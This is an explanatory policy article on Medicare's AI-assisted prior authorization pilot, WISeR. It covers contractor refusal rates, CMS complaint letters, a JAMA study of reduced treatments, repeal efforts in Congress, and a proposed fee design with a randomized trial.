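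Most of what the public knows about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first 1,000 or so pages that CMS handed over. EFF reports that, according to these records, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that a Washington contractor approved 47% of requests through March 30. In Texas, 62% of requests were initially approved, according to early data cited by National Law Review.

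These approval rates are low, but they do not measure how many refusals were wrong. CMS had picked treatments it suspected doctors of overusing, and doctors were still learning what to send.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second batch of records on October 27, which includes letters from CMS to four of the six companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the contents of the letters and the replies.

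| Company | CMS's complaint | Reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | February 6: 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | February 20: its online portal had missed an extended deadline | None |
| Zyter (Arizona) | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said it had joined a month late, and that the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
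| Virtix Health (Washington) | March 17: blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denial that raised questions | None |

CMS told Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed further deadlines. Zyter said its process was meeting the pilot's deadlines by February 28.

Hanson also reports an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had once completed in about two weeks. Hospitals also said they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. The survey is small, covers one state and comes from organizations that dislike the extra work, but individual cases fit it. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain. Virtix refused his injection after three weeks, and approval took another four. CBS News'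 *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because nobody had told him before his first trip that he needed approval.

CMS defends the pilot by pointing to its safeguards and to earlier programs. In its request for applications, CMS says that prior authorization helped cut Medicare's half-yearly spending on a group of outpatient treatments from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for routine ambulance trips found no rise in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that supports WISeR, argues that Medicare's usual practice of paying first and chasing bad claims later invites fraud. The earlier programs are reasonable evidence that prior authorization can save money safely,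 but they don't test the effect of paying reviewers a share of the savings, which CMS itself calls a novel approach.

### Start-up failures and incentives

Most of the failures in the letters look like the result of a rushed start, since a late letter earns a company nothing and lowers its quality score. The clearest evidence comes from Innovaccer. EFF reports that about a month before the launch, the company told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. A company interested only in its fee would have done the opposite. CMS still launched on schedule, six months after announcing the pilot.

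Virtix's refusals are harder to explain. Unclear instructions or poor paperwork could have caused them, but Virtix also earned a fee for each refusal that nobody overturned. It should have earned nothing for refusing Edgerly's injection, because it later approved it, but he still waited seven weeks.

Later data could separate the two causes. Start-up failures should fade as companies repair their software and doctors learn the forms. Any effect of the fee should last and be strongest for expensive treatments and for clinics that rarely resubmit. If independent reviewers found that wrong refusals were as common for $500 injections as for $17,200 implants, the fee would be a less likely cause.

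### Fewer treatments

The best evidence on the pilot's effects is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October. They compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country, a method called difference-in-differences. HealthDay (2026) reports that in the first six months, spinal injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level and the other covered services by 19.5%. In their data, that is about 110 fewer visits for injections and 56 fewer for the other services per state per month, or about 6,000 visits in all.

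Services that did not need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget, so it is unlikely that patients in the six states were just seeing doctors less. The 19.5% is less certain than the 15.0%, because Medicare also cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide on the day WISeR began. The comparison removes the effect of that cut only if clinics everywhere reacted to it the same way. They may not have, since KFF found that spending per person on skin substitutes in 2024 ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma.

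Some of the missing treatments may only have been delayed. If every injection were delayed by four weeks, a 26-week count would fall by 4/26, or about 15%, even though every patient eventually got one. Delays that long in all six states are unlikely, but monthly figures would show whether use recovered as the backlogs cleared.

Even a lasting fall in injections could be good or bad. Suppose doctors used to give 200 injections, of which 60 were unnecessary, and the pilot cuts the total by 30.

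| | Before | Removes only unnecessary injections | Removes injections regardless of need | Removes only needed injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 140 | 140 | 119 | 110 |
| Unnecessary | 60 | 30 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 170 | 170 |

The study would find a 15% fall in all three cases, and the companies could earn the same fees. Neprash said she and Barnett could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, researchers would need to examine the refused patients' medical records or follow their health.

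### WISeR in Congress

WISeR is still running as of early December 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, ruled in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The ruling gave opponents 60 days to force votes on repeal, according to *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's Hospital Review). In July, the Senate refused, 46–50, to take up a repeal resolution. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

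Opposition in the House has been broader. In June its Republican-led Appropriations Committee amended a spending bill by voice vote to bar federal money for the pilot, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary law that left the pilot in place. That law expires on December 11, so opponents can try again in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, but a repeal would still need the president's signature.

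CMS has considered expanding the pilot. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A wrong refusal that nobody contests would do far more harm in those areas than with elective procedures.

### A better metric

CMS could pay the company the same amount for approvals and refusals, and deduct money for wrong decisions of either kind. Each quarter, independent clinicians would review a random sample of 400 requests without knowing what the company had decided. They would first obtain any records missing from the file, so that a refusal over paperwork counted as wrong if the patient qualified. The sample would include refusals that nobody had contested.

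Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests a quarter at $75 each, or $750,000. The reviewers find eight wrong refusals and 12 wrong approvals among the 400, which represent 200 and 300 of the full 10,000. If CMS deducts $500 for each wrong refusal and $250 for each wrong approval, the company receives

$750,000 − 200 × $500 − 300 × $250 = $575,000.

Under these terms, each additional wrong refusal costs the company $500 on average, whereas under the present fee it could earn the company $4,171. The deduction for wrong approvals gives the company a reason to keep looking for waste. CMS could set both amounts higher for more expensive treatments. The company also no longer loses money when doctors learn the rules and send better requests.

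With only one quarter's sample, the estimate of 200 wrong refusals has a margin of error of about 137 either way, which could move the payment by $68,500. Basing the deductions on a full year of samples would halve the margin. If CMS insisted on still paying the company a share of the savings, it could instead reduce the fees by one and a half times the proportion of refusals that reviewers find wrong, so that the company would lose money on a typical wrong refusal. The company would still profit from refusing borderline cases where reviewers were likely to uphold the refusal.

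Companion measures should cover harms that a review of decisions would miss. Such measures include the number of days patients wait, the share of refused patients who receive no other treatment, and the use of opioids and emergency care after a refusal.

### A trial of the fee

To test the new fee, CMS could randomly assign clinics in each state to one of three groups. The company would review requests from the first group under the current fee and from the second under the new one. The third group would need no approval, as in the other 44 states. The company has to know which fee applies to each clinic, because the trial is meant to show how the company responds to the fee.

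Independent clinicians would judge a random sample of requests from the first two groups without knowing which group a request came from or what the company decided. Suppose the company wrongly refuses 8% of requests under the present fee and 5% under the new one. CMS would need about 1,055 requests per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the formula used earlier to compare two agents. Because requests from the same clinic tend to be similar, CMS would need more, perhaps 1,500 per group.

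The trial should also follow patients in all three groups for a year, including those whose doctors never sent a request. It would record their pain, mobility, later operations, hospital stays and total Medicare spending. If patients in the unreviewed group received more injections but had no less pain, the review mostly prevented wasteful care. If the unreviewed patients did better, the review blocked care that people needed. A higher rate of wrong refusals under the present fee than under the new one would be direct evidence that the present payment rule causes harm. The trial might understate that effect, since a company could use the same software and staff under both fees and would know that CMS was watching.

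CMS could estimate much sooner how many patients with uncontested refusals actually qualified. It could obtain the full medical records for 300 such refusals from the first half of 2026 and have independent clinicians review them. If 20% of the patients qualified, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. CMS could then contact the patients whom the companies had wrongly refused.
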